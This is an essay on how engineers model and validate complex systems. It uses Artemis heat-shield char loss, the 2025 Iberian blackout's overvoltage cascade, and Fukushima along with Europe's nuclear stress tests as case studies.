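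The result counts strongly against Camarda's claim that the new path would do little. If 40 per cent of the damage on Artemis I had come from causes that the new path did not address, a similar shield should have lost char in about 40 places. The new shield, which was less permeable than the first, lost char in nine. The estimate of 40 is rough because Camarda's percentage covered only the medium and large chunks. Aircraft filmed the re-entry, and the footage may show when the remaining pieces came off.

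The flight does not resolve his other complaint, that no validated model could predict how much of the shield would break away. Before the landing, Howard Hu, who managed the Orion programme, told Krishna to expect some char loss but less than on Artemis I. Many models would pass a test that broad, and a forecast of between five and fifteen sites of char loss would have been harder to meet.

A single flight, counted only as a success or failure, provides very little evidence of safety. After one success, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 95 per cent. Counting Artemis I as another success lowers the bound to 78 per cent, although the two flights followed different paths. Confidence in the shield has to come from physical measurements, such as temperatures and the depth of the remaining Avcoat, which show how far each flight was from failure.

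NASA is still examining the Artemis II heat shield. In August, technicians at Marshall began taking samples from the shield and X-raying its interior, and they are comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much material wore away, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). For Artemis III and later flights, NASA is switching to more permeable Avcoat, which Hill expects to prevent char loss and restore much of the lost range. Artemis II supports this expectation only indirectly, since it flew an impermeable shield on a short path.

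Laboratory work may eventually supply better models. *X-Rays and AI Reveal How Spacecraft Heat Shields Burn in Real Time* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes how researchers at the Advanced Light Source in California took three-dimensional X-ray images of heat-shield materials as they broke down. In one material, the ground-cork filler vaporised quickly and left hollow spaces. A silicone-based material developed branching channels that let gas out. Engineers could use such images to calculate how permeability changes during heating.

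The experiment's chamber reached only 900°C, the temperature at which these materials begin to break down, and had no fast airflow. The researchers also took quick, less detailed scans and sharpened them with a neural network, so some of the fine structure is estimated. They had not yet updated the simulations that engineers use to design shields.

### Extrapolation and missing mechanism

A simple input check would have exposed the problem with Crater. Its test pieces were about 3 cubic inches and the foam was about 1,200, so a program could have blocked the result or attached a warning. Tests with larger blocks might then have produced a better formula for tiles. The engineers knew roughly how big the foam was, but no rule required them to stop trusting the tool beyond a certain size.

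Engineers assumed before Artemis I that gas would escape from Orion's Avcoat heat shield, so their models left out the mechanism that caused the char loss. Changing the erosion rate or heat conductivity in such a model makes the char thicker or thinner, but no setting makes a chunk blow out and leave a cavity beside intact material. Engineers had to add gas pressure and the Avcoat's permeability to the model before they could explain the damage.

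The two faults can also occur together. The heating between Orion's dips was below the range of the earlier ground tests, so checking the inputs could have helped there too. But the check would have needed a lower limit for the heating rate, which engineers have little reason to set when they are worried about a shield burning through.

The Artemis I launch tower had a similar problem. NASA's acoustic tests concentrated on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20, so engineers filled the gap mainly with space shuttle data. During the launch, vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz shook open the tower's electrical cabinets, and corrosive exhaust got in. Repairs cost more than 26 million dollars, about five times what NASA had set aside. Engineers updated their predictions with measurements from the launch and strengthened the tower, which had minimal damage after the Artemis II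 launch.

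## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A national power grid connects thousands of machines that belong to different owners, so nobody can cut it up and examine every part, as NASA could with Orion's heat shield. To simulate the grid, its operator has to know or assume how each machine will respond to a disturbance.

Shortly after 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Within about 90 seconds, power plants had disconnected one after another because the voltage was too high. About 55 million people lost power, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. In its final report, published in March 2026, the panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors. ENTSO-E's summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), calls the event the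 first of its kind.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so power plants have protective relays that measure the voltage and open a switch if it stays above a set threshold for a set time.

In an alternating-current grid, the voltage swings back and forth 50 times a second. Coils, such as those in motors, store energy in a magnetic field and release it twice in every cycle. Capacitors do the same with energy in an electric field, storing it while coils release it. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow of energy, which does no useful work over a full cycle. Its unit is the megavolt-ampere reactive (MVAr). Engineers say that coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and that capacitors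 produce it, which raises the voltage.

A transmission line acts as both a coil and a capacitor. Its net production of reactive power is roughly

Q = BV² − XI²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X depend on the line's capacitance and inductance. The voltage changes little in normal use, so the current determines the sign. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. The voltage therefore tends to rise when less power flows across a grid.

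Sending reactive power a long way requires a large voltage difference between the two ends, so operators have to control voltage with equipment near the problem. The big rotating generators in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants can quickly and smoothly adjust how much reactive power they absorb. Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power, and operators switch them on and off. Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can also adjust reactive power in response to the voltage.

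Portugal used this ability of inverters, but Spain did not. Spanish solar and wind plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that each absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to its output, whatever the voltage. For a power factor pf and an output P, the amount is

Q = P × tan(arccos pf).

A plant operating at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 20 MVAr for every 100 megawatts (MW) it generates. If its output halves, its absorption also halves, even when the voltage is already too high.

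### From oscillations to a blackout

Generators across continental Europe rotate in step, linked by electromagnetic forces like weights on elastic strings. A disturbance can make the generators in one region oscillate against those in another, and inverter control programs can also cause oscillations. Iberia had one oscillation of each kind in the half hour before the blackout.

The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten transmission lines and reduced exports to France to damp the oscillations. It also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage had dipped during the swings. These steps stopped the oscillations, but all of them raised the voltage. The reconnected lines reduced the load on neighbouring lines, lower exports reduced the current, and fewer reactors were left to absorb reactive power. At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits.

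| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Iberia's grid oscillates at 0.63 cycles per second because of an inverter-based plant |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Iberia's generators swing against those of eastern Europe at 0.21 cycles per second |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones reduce output or disconnect (208 MW); net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW |
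| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the blackout is total |

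The transformer near Granada disconnected although the transmission voltage there was only 417.9 kV, well below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. This happened because the relay measured the voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side, where a fixed setting made it higher, relative to its nominal value, than on the 400 kV side (Albustami and Taha, 2025, *The Iberian Blackout*, since revised to use the panel's final report).

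The plants behind that transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so the voltage rose further when they disconnected. The lines also carried less current and therefore absorbed less reactive power. The higher voltage then triggered relays at other plants, which disconnected those plants too. Each relay protected the equipment next to it, but together the relays removed much of what was holding the voltage down, which made the cascade emergent in the same sense as the sway of the Millennium Bridge.

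A simplified calculation shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose that losing 1 MVAr of absorption raises the voltage by s kilovolts, and that each extra kilovolt disconnects plants that were absorbing d MVAr. An initial loss of q then causes further losses of sdq, (sd)²q and so on. If sd is less than 1, the losses add up to

q/(1 − sd).

An initial loss of 100 MVAr grows to 200 MVAr if sd is 0.5, and to 1,000 MVAr if it is 0.9. If sd is 1 or more, plants keep disconnecting until none are left. Fast voltage control makes s smaller, while relay thresholds set close together just above the normal voltage make d larger. Spain had too little fast control and very little margin between the permitted voltage and the thresholds. Its rules allowed the grid to reach 435 kV but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy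 of a Blackout*.

As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic systems cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand. This standard defence against a shortage of generation made the overvoltage worse, because the customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power and the lines became even less loaded. But Bialek reports that keeping those customers connected would not have prevented the blackout.

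### Why the usual check does not cover a cascade

Grid operators normally plan for the loss of any one large element, such as a power station, a transformer or a line. Engineers call this the N−1 criterion, because a grid with N elements must still work with N−1. A program simulates the loss of each element in turn, calculates the flows and voltages after the grid has settled, and reports any that exceed a limit.

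In the minute before the Granada trip, however, the voltage rose without the loss of any large element, as many plants changed their output at about the same time. The check looks at voltages on the transmission grid, but many of the relays that mattered measured voltage inside plants or behind transformers. It also calculates only the settled state, so it can't show whether a relay will act before the voltage controls do.

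That timing was decisive in Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the association's briefing for journalists, says that about 58 per cent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and could not do so in time. In France, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

Testing the loss of several elements at once would be a much larger task, because a grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. A more fundamental problem is that the N−1 criterion assumes that failures are independent and therefore rarely coincide. If each of three plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disconnecting in a given hour, the chance that all three do so independently is one in a trillion. But if the same high voltage would disconnect all three, the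 chance of losing them together is the chance of that high voltage occurring.

A dynamic simulation, which calculates how voltages and controls change from moment to moment, can follow this kind of cascade only if it includes the relay settings and a realistic model of how each plant responds.

### What the operator's studies assumed

Operators run simulations a day ahead to decide which plants they need for voltage control, and again during the day as conditions change. Red Eléctrica (2025) said in June that it had, as usual, assumed in its daily calculations that all generators would comply with the rules.

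The panel found that many power plants did not perform as required. The reactive power of several large conventional generators matched the required value less than 75 per cent of the time, and Spanish rules set no financial penalty for this. Red Eléctrica checked their performance only afterwards, from 12 samples an hour. Some plants had relay thresholds below the required level, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief rise in voltage to pass.

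Local grid companies also had no data on the actual output of generators smaller than 1 MW, such as rooftop solar systems, pv magazine reports. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop systems disconnected as the transmission voltage rose. Their inverters disconnect if the household voltage stays above 253 volts for 1.5 seconds, so a voltage rise in the national grid could switch off many of them at once. The disconnections looked like a rise in demand to operators who couldn't see the rooftop systems' output.

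Most of the reactive power absorption that held the voltage down also came from the plants with a fixed power factor, and it would stop as soon as they disconnected. Just before the final rise, those in southern Spain were absorbing about 2,300 MVAr, and the conventional generators only 74.

None of this shows that Red Eléctrica's simulations were wrong about the conditions its staff chose to simulate. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that the reports it examined did not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review, and it relied on the panel's factual report of October 2025. EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning.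 Typical control-room tools repeat their analysis every five or ten minutes, so a quick series of actions can change the grid before the next result.

The evidence supports a narrower criticism of the studies. A calculation that assumes every generator follows the rules can't show what will happen when some do not. Red Eléctrica could have tested that case, without any new physics, by repeating its calculation with generators providing only part of the required absorption.

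### Whether the blackout was foreseeable

Some experts see the blackout mainly as a failure of operation and regulation. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that the conditions were challenging but "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Red Eléctrica already knew that renewable plants should help control voltage, and it was waiting for the regulator to approve a rule change. Morão's *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (2026) likewise argues that the root cause was more institutional than technological.

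There had also been warnings before the blackout. EPRI describes persistent overvoltage in Spain, with repeated breaches of the limits and frequent disconnections. On 28 April, fewer large generators were available for voltage control than on any earlier day of 2025. One plant had dropped out after a fire, and its replacement did not connect in time. Portugal, where renewable plants larger than 1 MW help to control voltage, had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down the Portuguese grid as well.

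Red Eléctrica (2025) has disputed parts of this criticism, pointing out in October 2025 that more than 40 conventional units with a duty to control voltage were connected during the hour of the blackout. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants under the operator's control for this purpose. The figures count different things, and neither measures how much reactive power the units absorbed. Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026 and had not announced any results by August.

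Albustami and Taha distinguish between the blackout's mechanism and its exact course. Engineers could have foreseen the mechanism because the narrow margins, fixed power factors and manual reactors were all visible beforehand. The minute-by-minute course was much harder to predict because it depended on two oscillations, the response to them, changes in output and the settings of individual relays.

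Engineers could have named overvoltage as a hazard before the blackout, and the blackout is weak evidence that simulation cannot handle it. It is much stronger evidence that a known hazard can be missing from the cases an operator studies. But better rules would not remove every surprise. Bialek warns that engineers still don't fully understand how thousands of inverters behave together, because their behaviour depends on software as well as on the physics of rotating machines.

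### Reconstructing the event

The panel's models reproduced the event only in part, even though the panel had months to work and knew the outcome. The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models, which calculate a series of settled states, reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of the rise. Unrecorded disconnections and fast changes that static models leave out may each explain some of the gap.

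Some plant owners told the panel that they had no fault records. WattClarity's *Final Report released* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that clocks were not accurate enough to establish the exact order of many events, and that its list of trips may be incomplete. Without fault records, investigators can't always tell whether a model or its inputs were wrong.

The panel also simulated changes that might have prevented the collapse. It found that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade, but that much higher inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating machines to changes in speed, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid. These findings fit the physics of the event, but nobody can repeat the event to test them.

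Albustami and Taha built a more detailed dynamic reconstruction by adapting a test grid with 2,000 junctions. They weakened its link to the surrounding grid, added surplus reactive power, and set the voltage at the most exposed plant below its relay threshold by 1 per cent of the nominal voltage. They then reduced the output of renewable plants by 708 MW over 48 seconds. The first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, 14 more followed within two seconds, and the area soon separated from the rest of the grid. They repeated the run, changing one condition at a time.

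| Change to the reconstruction | Plant output lost before separation | Time from first trip to separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,209 MW | 4.1 seconds |
| Renewable output does not fall | None | No separation |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | None | No separation |
| Absorption continues after a plant disconnects | 1,782 MW | 40.0 seconds |
| Starting margin of 2 per cent | 2,597 MW | 9.9 seconds |
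| Starting margin of 3 per cent | 1,036 MW | 17.2 seconds |

The simulations support the explanation of the feedback loop. When the simulated plants helped control the voltage, none disconnected. When they continued to absorb reactive power after tripping, the rapid cascade stopped after five plants, and the area separated only later, through a growing oscillation.

The match with the real event is weaker as a test of the model. The researchers knew what had happened when they chose the strength of the link, the surplus and the margin. In the table, raising the margin alone from 1 to 3 per cent, a change of about 8 kV on a 400 kV line, cuts the loss of plant output by two thirds. The simulated voltage also rose more slowly than the real one, and a different plant disconnected first. Albustami and Taha compare their 4.1 seconds with the 5.1 seconds between the first Badajoz trip and the separation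 from France, but the real interval was about 24 seconds if counted from the Granada trip.

A reconstruction can show that a mechanism is sufficient to cause an event. A prediction made beforehand is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the model to fit the answer. The two researchers also built a fast screening method that could make such predictions. When they applied it to the reconstructed grid as it was before the fall in output, it flagged that fall as dangerous, along with 45 of 73 other possible events. No plant it classified as safe disconnected within the period it covered. But they checked the method against slower simulations of the same models, which is closer to verification than to validation. They say it has yet to be compared with field measurements.

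The method's results depend heavily on the missing data. On four standard test grids with 185 possible events, it could declare 110 events safe using voltage measurements from inside the plants, but none using measurements from the transmission grid alone. When the relay thresholds were uncertain by 1 per cent of nominal voltage, it could declare only one event safe across the three larger grids.

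### Checking models against real plants

North American engineers had already found that solar plants could behave differently from their models. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated disturbances near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. Solar plants had cut their output in response to faults elsewhere on the grid, and many of the plants' models did not reproduce this. A plant could therefore pass a planning study based on its model but fail in the same conditions on the real grid.

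NERC then issued an alert about deficient models of inverter-based plants in June 2024 and a more serious one about both models and performance in May 2025, according to a presentation by the consultant Quint (2025). NERC recommends that models use "as-left" settings, the ones that technicians actually left in the equipment, and that manufacturers verify the model of each site. It also recommends electromagnetic transient models, which calculate the voltage wave in very small time steps. Ordinary grid models track only the wave's size and timing, so they can miss a relay or control that reacts within a single cycle.

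Slides from a NERC workshop describe validation in stages. Engineers compare a single inverter with its model, build a model of the whole plant, and then compare that model with measurements when the plant starts operating. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2025) concerns a draft standard for validating models of whole grids that contain such plants. The *DWG Procedure Manual* (2026), a guide to dynamic models from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, has separate sections on validating models and on unacceptable models.

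Small disturbances are useful for this work because they happen often, and each one can test a model's predictions. Engineers can choose a model before a disturbance, then feed in the voltage recorded at a plant and compare the computed response with the real one. However, an event that stays below a relay's threshold reveals little about where the threshold is. To find it, engineers have to inspect the relay's setting or test the relay with an artificial signal.

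The European panel similarly recommends that grid operators verify the protection settings of generators and investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, before such disconnections contribute to a larger failure. Operators should also save a common model of the European grid immediately after a major event, so that investigators start from the same state. The panel also wants shunt reactors to switch automatically. Spain has meanwhile begun to let renewable plants control voltage.

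Physical tests also matter for recovery. After a blackout, some power stations must perform a black start, starting without power from the grid and then supplying a small area that operators gradually enlarge. On 28 April, several attempts failed, including in Galicia, Cantabria and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power there from neighbouring areas. Some generators were hard to start, and telephone systems failed at power plants and local grid companies. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years, with different types of generator and demand. It also recommends joint exercises and communications that can work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network.

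## Fukushima and the European nuclear stress tests

A nuclear power plant needs electricity to cool its fuel even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. In a large reactor, this decay heat averages about 30 megawatts over the first eight hours, enough to melt the fuel if the water around it boils away. If the grid fails, diesel generators run the cooling pumps, and batteries power the instruments and some of the valves.

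On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and stopped every working generator except one at unit 6, according to TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. Fuel melted in three reactors, and hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings. More than 100,000 people had to leave the area.

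### Choosing the worst wave

A plant's design basis is the set of events it must withstand without losing its safety functions. For natural hazards, engineers choose the worst earthquake or flood from historical records and models. The 1966 permit for Fukushima Daiichi relied on the highest water level recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake, 3.1 metres above the local reference level. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres and the main buildings of units 1 to 4 at 10 metres.

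A historical record can easily be too short to include a rare event. Suppose a type of tsunami strikes a coast once in 1,000 years on average, at random times. The chance that a 400-year record contains none is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. The chance that one strikes during a plant's 40 years of operation is about 4 per cent, which is high for an event that could melt the cores of several reactors.

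When designing nuclear plants, engineers in other countries commonly assumed an earthquake stronger than the largest on record, striking as close to the plant as possible. The designers of Fukushima Daiichi's first two units did not, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. Earthquakes of about magnitude 9 had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964, in similar geological settings, but Japanese seismologists did not agree that one could happen off Fukushima.

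In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a better method for estimating the tsunami height a plant should be designed for. Engineers reproduce the largest historical tsunami in a simulation, then vary the position, direction and other properties of the fault over many runs and design for the highest wave. On average, this wave is about twice as high as the largest historical tsunami. For Fukushima Daiichi the method gave 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some pump motors.

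The method's standard set of earthquake sources included none in the stretch of the Japan Trench off the plant, because no large earthquake had been recorded there. All the runs therefore simulated variations of earthquakes elsewhere.

### The 2008 calculation

In July 2002, however, Japan's official earthquake research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers simulated the tsunami that such an earthquake could cause at the plant. They had no fault model for that stretch of the trench, so they took the model of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake that happened further north in 1896 and moved it to the trench off Fukushima. The simulated water reached 15.7 metres on the south side of the main buildings.

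| Estimate or event | Height above the local reference level |
|---|---|
| 1966 permit | 3.1 m |
| 2002 standard method | 5.4 to 5.7 m |
| 2008 trial, 1896 earthquake moved south | 8.4 to 10.2 m at the water intakes, up to 15.7 m near units 1 to 4 |
| 2008 trial, models of a tsunami in the year 869 | 7.8 to 8.9 m at the water intakes |
| 2009 standard method, newer seabed data | 5.4 to 6.1 m |
| 2011 tsunami | about 13 m at the shore, 11.5 to 15.5 m around units 1 to 4 |

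The simulated 15.7 metres was close to the flood height of 2011 partly by luck. The 2011 earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released about 11 times as much energy as the simulated one, at magnitude 8.3, and the real wave at the shore was 3 to 5 metres higher than in the simulation. Neither TEPCO nor the research body had expected several parts of the trench to slip together. The calculation was still useful despite its imprecision, because any flood well above 10 metres would reach the buildings that housed the safety equipment.

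### Why TEPCO did not act

TEPCO's civil engineers presented the result on 10 June 2008 to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division, who asked for more work on countermeasures. On 31 July they described an offshore breakwater that would take about four years to build, cost several tens of billions of yen, and lower the water at the pumps by only 1 or 2 metres. A longer breakwater, combined with a seawall on land, could protect the buildings, but it might reflect the wave towards neighbouring communities.

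Muto and Masao Yoshida, who managed the department responsible, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to develop a fault model for the trench. Until then, TEPCO would keep using the 2002 method, which they considered conservative. The company formally made the request in June 2009, and the society was still working on the model when the tsunami struck.

TEPCO has defended the decision by pointing out that experts disagreed. One had advised it to include an earthquake off Fukushima in its safety review, while another called this a difficult question. The government's disaster prevention council had also left such an earthquake out of its plans. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman described the calculation as a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

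Other evidence counts against TEPCO. An expert from the research body told the company that it would need positive evidence to ignore the body's opinion. An internal TEPCO paper from September 2008 described measures against a higher tsunami as "indispensable", according to the news article *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*. The IAEA notes that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates, and that the regulator did not demand prompt action.

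Japanese courts have also disagreed. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025, ruling that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). That ruling settles more about liability than about engineering, because a company needs much weaker evidence to justify an inexpensive precaution than a court needs to hold someone responsible for a disaster.

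All the options in TEPCO's account of the July meeting were meant to keep the wave out, so they were expensive and their design depended on a disputed wave height. TEPCO could also have prepared the plant for flooding. The IAEA points out that key safety equipment was neither in watertight rooms nor on higher ground. In 2011 the one air-cooled generator that kept running at unit 6 also supplied unit 5, and staff brought both reactors to a safe shutdown. TEPCO could have seen the value of protecting a few more generators just by asking what would stop working if water reached the buildings.

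### The stress test procedure

Two weeks after the accident, European Union leaders asked for a safety review of all the Union's nuclear plants. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings together national regulators, agreed the method with the European Commission in May 2011. The review covered 147 reactors in 17 countries, including Switzerland and Ukraine, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*. Most of the work took place on paper, in these steps:

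1. Operators started from the design basis and assumed ever larger earthquakes and floods until a safety function failed. They recorded the margin between the design basis and that point.
2. They assumed that the plant lost electricity, whatever the cause. They first removed outside power, then the ordinary diesel generators, and finally any other permanent generators, which left only batteries.
3. They removed the ultimate heat sink, the river, sea or cooling tower that takes away the plant's heat, and then combined this with the loss of power.
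4. At each stage they calculated how long the fuel would stay safe, looked for cliff edges, and listed what staff could do in the time available.
5. They examined how staff would limit the release of radioactive material if the fuel melted anyway.
6. National regulators checked the operators' reports, and experts from other countries then reviewed the regulators' work.

Operators delivered their reports by the end of October 2011 and regulators by the end of December. Eighty reviewers from 24 nations carried out the peer review from January to April 2012, according to ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012). Teams of eight visited each country for several days.

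### Starting from the lost function

A conventional risk analysis starts from causes. It estimates the yearly rate of fuel damage as roughly

Σ (rate of cause i) × (probability that cause i leads to damage),

where the sum runs over all the causes that the analysts have listed. A cause that is not on the list adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. TEPCO's standard method left out the trench off Fukushima in just this way.

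Steps 2 to 4 of the stress tests start from the lost function instead. Let t_d be the time from the loss of cooling to fuel damage, and t_r the time that staff need to restore cooling. The fuel is damaged if

t_r > t_d.

The value of t_d depends mainly on how much heat the fuel produces and how much water is available to absorb it. This value is the same whether a wave, a fire or a saboteur stopped the pumps, so the calculation also covers causes nobody has listed, as long as they do nothing except stop the pumps.

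Many causes also change t_d or t_r. An earthquake can break a pipe, which shortens t_d, or block the road a spare generator needs, which lengthens t_r. Analysts using the method can also miss a connection between systems. Unit 4 at Fukushima had no fuel in its reactor, yet its building exploded, probably because hydrogen flowed in from unit 3 when staff released pressure there. And because the method leaves out how often each cause occurs, an operator cannot use it to determine which improvement would reduce the risk most.

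### Eighteen hours at Zaporizhzhia

The *National Report on Stress Test Results* (2011), by the State Nuclear Regulatory Inspectorate of Ukraine, contains a detailed example for unit 5 of the Zaporizhzhia plant, one of six 1,000-megawatt reactors there. The analysts assumed that the reactor was at full power when it lost its heat sink and all electricity except from its batteries. They used RELAP, a program that simulates the flow of water and steam in a reactor, to calculate what would follow.

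In this type of reactor, hot water from the core passes through tubes in the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. When the pumps stop, the water in the reactor keeps circulating because hot water rises, and the steam escapes into the air through valves. The steam generators hold 120 tonnes of water, and another 334 tonnes can flow into them from tanks in the turbine hall without pumps.

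A simple heat balance gives the time until this water is gone:

t = mh/P,

where m is the mass of water, h is the heat that each kilogram carries away (about 2 megajoules) and P is the decay heat. With 454,000 kilograms and 30 megawatts, t is about 30,000 seconds, or 8.4 hours. The detailed analysis gives 8.3 hours. After that, the reactor's own water boils off through its safety valves. By then the decay heat has fallen to about 22.5 megawatts, and this stage lasts another 10.3 hours.

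| Time after the loss | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The batteries run out, so operators lose their instruments and the powered valves that lower the pressure |
| 9 hours | Water in the reactor falls below its outlet pipes and stops circulating, so refilling the steam generators no longer helps |
| 16.5 hours | Operators have their last chance to intervene before the core heats up irreversibly |
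| More than 18 hours | The core suffers severe damage |

The analysts identified the first three times as cliff edges. A pump that arrives after eight hours can save the reactor by refilling the steam generators, but one that arrives after ten has to force water containing boric acid into the reactor itself, at higher pressure. Used fuel pools may leave even less time. In the worst case, with a whole core just unloaded into the pool, the fuel would exceed its temperature limits after about seven hours.

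The 18-hour figure assumes that staff manage to use the water in the turbine hall. Without it, the steam generators would boil dry in little more than two hours at the same rate. Once the batteries are empty, staff need a mobile power source to monitor the instruments and control the valves. The later limits may therefore not hold if the batteries last only their one-hour design time, although the analysts expected them to last longer.

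The calculation also showed that pumping 13 kilograms of water a second into one steam generator would be enough to prevent core damage. An ordinary fire engine can deliver 15 kilograms a second, but its 4.5-tonne tank would be empty in less than six minutes, and three days of cooling would take 3,370 tonnes for each reactor. The plant therefore had to plan for a water supply as well as a pump. The inspectorate proposed larger batteries, mobile generators and pumps, and several alternative sources of water.

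The analysts estimated that two older reactors at Ukraine's Rivne plant would have about 10 hours before severe core damage if their extra emergency pumps did not work. With those pumps, which have their own air-cooled diesel engines and 2,000 tonnes of water, the reactors could be cooled for more than two days before anyone had to refill the tanks.

### What changed in Europe

NucNet's *Final stress test report highlights four main areas for improvement* lists what the peer reviewers asked for: common European guidance on natural hazards and the margins beyond the design basis; regular safety reviews of every plant; prompt work to protect reactor containments, the sealed structures that hold back radioactive material; and better means of preventing and limiting accidents caused by natural hazards.

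After Fukushima, countries added backup power and water supplies and strengthened protection against extreme events, according to the IAEA. ENSREG agreed on an action plan in July 2012, and reviewers visited eight more power stations. NS Energy reported that each country then published a national plan, and that regulators arranged to review the plans together in April 2013.

### Objections to the tests

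Critics objected that the reviewers saw little of the plants themselves. In Germany the reviewers visited only Grafenrheinfeld, where they looked at emergency preparations and the availability of certain equipment. They did not evaluate the plant as a whole, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued*. The European Commission responded to this kind of criticism by obtaining additional visits, and noted that national authorities had inspected every operating plant after Fukushima.

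A core's 18-hour margin has to be calculated, because nobody can let a real reactor boil dry to test it. The calculation rests on well-understood physics. Assumptions about people and equipment, such as how quickly a crew can connect a pump in the dark, are weaker, but operators can test them physically. WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, called for a full assessment of emergency response plans, which the tests had not included.

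There was also a dispute about which causes the tests should cover. Regulators agreed to consider events such as aircraft crashes only after tough negotiations, according to AFP's *Brussels unhappy with Europe nuclear stress tests* (2012), and in April 2012 the EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, secured a promise of more concrete information about them. A separate group studied deliberate attacks, but its conclusions did not appear in the public report, as Nuclear Engineering International noted. Starting the analysis from the lost function partly addresses this dispute, because a crash that only cuts the power lines leaves operators as many hours to respond as a storm that does so. But a crash that also breaks open a building needs its own analysis.

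The operators assessed their own plants, and national regulators checked their work. Greenpeace's *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012) argued that some of those regulators were not independent of the industry, a weakness that had also contributed to the accident in Japan. Greenpeace did call the peer review a structural breakthrough. Foreign reviewers had less reason to protect a plant's reputation, although they still depended largely on the operator's data. WISE International pointed out that the reviewers also could not close a plant or refuse to extend its life.

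### Thirty days on diesel generators

Russian forces have occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022. Before the war, ten high-voltage lines connected it to the grid, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. At 16:56 on 23 September 2025, the plant lost the last of them. Its diesel generators started automatically and supplied it for 30 days. This was its tenth complete loss of outside power during the war and by far the longest, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP*.

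The stress test had covered a loss of outside power as its first stage, although it listed only natural extreme events. The inspectorate had concluded that the plant could cool its fuel for more than 72 hours without outside power. That figure was a minimum, and the plant exceeded it tenfold. However, some press reports in 2025, including Ukrainska Pravda's *Record blackout at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2025), described 72 hours as the longest that a plant may safely run this way.

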